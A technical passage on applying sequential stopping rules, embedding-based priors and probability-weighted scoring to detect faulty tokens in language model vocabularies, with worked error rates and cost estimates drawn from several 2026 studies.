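In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute tested a tool for deciding when to stop running trials. He used nine combinations of scoring method and difficulty, each with about 200 questions and ten answers per question. He ran all the planned trials and recorded where the tool would have stopped. Stopping there would have avoided between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

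That method stops when an average is precise enough, but a tool for finding faulty tokens needs a stopping rule for each token. In the example vocabulary, a few hundred randomly chosen tokens would be enough to estimate the share that fail a test to within 2.5 percentage points, so a tool using that method could stop without examining the other 99,000.

When a model's measured success rate falls below 1%, Pilditch's tool multiplies the width of its uncertainty interval by five before deciding whether to stop, which gives it a better chance of detecting a rare success. A token tester would need the same caution with rare failures. Pilditch also reports a simulation in which intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time, so even a narrow interval can miss the true value.

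Two studies apply the sequential probability ratio test itself. In simulated debates between language models, *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) used it to decide when the models had agreed. The debates took an average of 2.38 rounds, 52% fewer than the usual five, but only 24% fewer than a fixed-length test designed for the same error rates. The 52% figure is larger partly because the task required fewer than five rounds.

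The abstract of *AgentAssay* claims a 78% saving for agent tests, but the paper's worked example shows a smaller one. It compares a fixed test of 109 runs with a sequential test that needs an average of 52 runs if the agent still works and 34 if it has got worse. The figure of 34 looks too low, since Bhardwaj's own formulas give about 54 runs in both cases, or about half as many as the fixed test.

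### Starting from the embedding

A tool that screens tokens by their embeddings usually tests everything above a cutoff and nothing below it. But Land and Bartolo point out that their measures rank tokens without giving a definite threshold. A tool could instead use the ranking to set each token's starting score. It would then test every token, but need less evidence to clear the ordinary-looking ones.

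The full run on OLMo v1.7 shows how this would work. Of the 993 tokens that looked least trained, 175 were faulty, compared with 16 of the other 48,582. The odds of a fault (faulty tokens divided by normal ones) are about 55 times as high in the first group as in the whole vocabulary, and about 12 times lower in the second. The starting scores are the logarithms of these ratios:

least-trained 2%: ln 55 = +4.0

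all other tokens: −ln 12 = −2.5

With the same limits as before, a token in the first group needs two failures in a row to be flagged and six passes in a row to be cleared. A token in the second group needs four failures in a row to be flagged and two passes in a row to be cleared.

If the ranking works as well on the example vocabulary as it did on OLMo, the top 2,000 tokens would include 458 of the 500 faulty ones. The sequential test would then need about 241,000 prompts instead of 353,000, with about 2 misses and 16 false alarms. Testing only the top 2,000 tokens would leave the other 42 faulty ones untested.

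Faulty tokens with ordinary embeddings are probably milder cases, but this calculation assumes that they fail tests as often as the others. If those 42 tokens fail only 65% of their tests, the tool misses about 7 of them, because two passes are no longer strong evidence that a token is sound. A team can limit the risk by moving the starting score only part of the way, or by requiring three passes from every token.

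The starting odds also have to suit the model. The embedding ranking found at most 35% of the known faults in Llama-2-7B-chat, so a tool using odds taken from OLMo would clear that model's tokens far too readily. A team could first test a few hundred tokens from different parts of the ranking and set the odds from the results.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use earlier knowledge in a similar way. They use older models' results to predict which questions a new model will answer correctly, then choose the next question based on those predictions. In their analysis, uncertainty about the new model's score shrinks more slowly when the predictions are wrong or when their choices concentrate on too few questions.

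### Keeping the probabilities

A pass-or-fail rule counts a pass at 51% the same as a pass at 99.9%, though the first should leave more doubt. A tool that can read the model's probabilities can score the two passes differently.

Suppose a prompt gives the following results, with any probability of at least 50% counting as a pass:

| Probability of the right token | Share of normal tokens | Share of faulty tokens | Change in score |
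|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 85% | 5% | −2.83 |
| 50% to 90% | 10% | 15% | +0.41 |
| below 50% | 5% | 80% | +2.77 |

The failure rates are still 5% and 80%, but a confident pass now counts for almost twice as much as an ordinary pass did, so two are enough to clear a token. A hesitant pass moves the score slightly towards "faulty". By Wald's approximation, the expected number of tests for a normal token falls from 3.4 to about 2.1.

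The shares in this table are invented, but Pilditch's results support the same conclusion. His tool saved an average of 95% of trials when scores could take any value on a scale, and 73% when each answer was either right or wrong.

To set the scores, a team needs probabilities for tokens it already knows to be faulty or normal, ideally from the same model, because scores from another model may not transfer. In Jamba v0.1, for example, Land and Bartolo found output probabilities unusually close to 1. The method also works best when the right answer is a single token, and many closed models don't reveal the probabilities it needs.

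### Testing the neighbours of known faults

Faulty tokens tend to have similar embeddings, so the tokens closest to a confirmed fault are more likely than average to be faulty. Wu and colleagues found that GlitchMiner's search, which moves between neighbouring tokens, works about as well from a random starting token as from the one with the shortest embedding. Its results dropped sharply when they removed the restriction to nearby tokens, although part of that drop is due to how the tool estimates entropy.

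A team could take the ten nearest neighbours of each of the 493 faulty tokens that the two-stage design finds and run five new tests on each neighbour, which would take at most about 25,000 prompts. But only 7 faulty tokens are left to find, and if nearly all the neighbours are normal, a two-of-five rule would add as many as 111 false alarms. The extra tests make more sense after a procedure that misses many faulty tokens, such as the all-failure rule or a strict embedding cutoff. They also can't find a faulty token that is far from every known one, so they don't replace a random check of the cleared tokens.

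An option that uses fewer resources is to raise the starting score of each neighbour before the sequential test begins. Each neighbour then needs more passes, but none is flagged just because of its position. The team would have to estimate how much to raise the score from the share of neighbours that turn out to be faulty.

### When to test every token

Running three 50-token prompts on each of 100,000 vocabulary entries uses 15 million input tokens. These cost $1.50 at an assumed price of $0.10 per million, or $15 at $1 per million. Ten-token answers add 3 million output tokens, for which companies usually charge a higher rate.

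At $1 per million, screening the vocabulary down to 2,000 tokens would save $14.70 of the $15. In the earlier example, that screening left out 50 faulty tokens, so the team would save about 29 cents for each faulty token it failed to test. For short prompts on a small model, price is little reason to leave any token untested.

The second stage adds 73,000 prompts, which cost about $3.70 at the same rate. If the tests are independent, these extra prompts prevent 45 misses and 400 false alarms. The two-stage design also flags 355 fewer tokens in total, which saves about six hours of work if a person spends a minute checking each flagged token.

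Concentrating tests on doubtful tokens makes more sense when each test is expensive. In *AgentAssay*, 7,605 agent runs cost $227, or about 3 cents each. At that price, 300,000 tests would cost about $9,000. Questions about meaning can cost even more if a person has to read the answers. A team could run cheap repetition and spelling prompts on every token and reserve the expensive tests for doubtful tokens and a random sample of the rest.

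Teams that run an open model on their own hardware need computing time for these tests. A full test of Gemma-2b-it took Zhang and colleagues nearly 60 hours. That may be acceptable once before a release, but not after every stage of training. A team could test the whole vocabulary at the start and end of training, and in between retest only the flagged tokens, the suspected ones and a fresh random sample of the rest.
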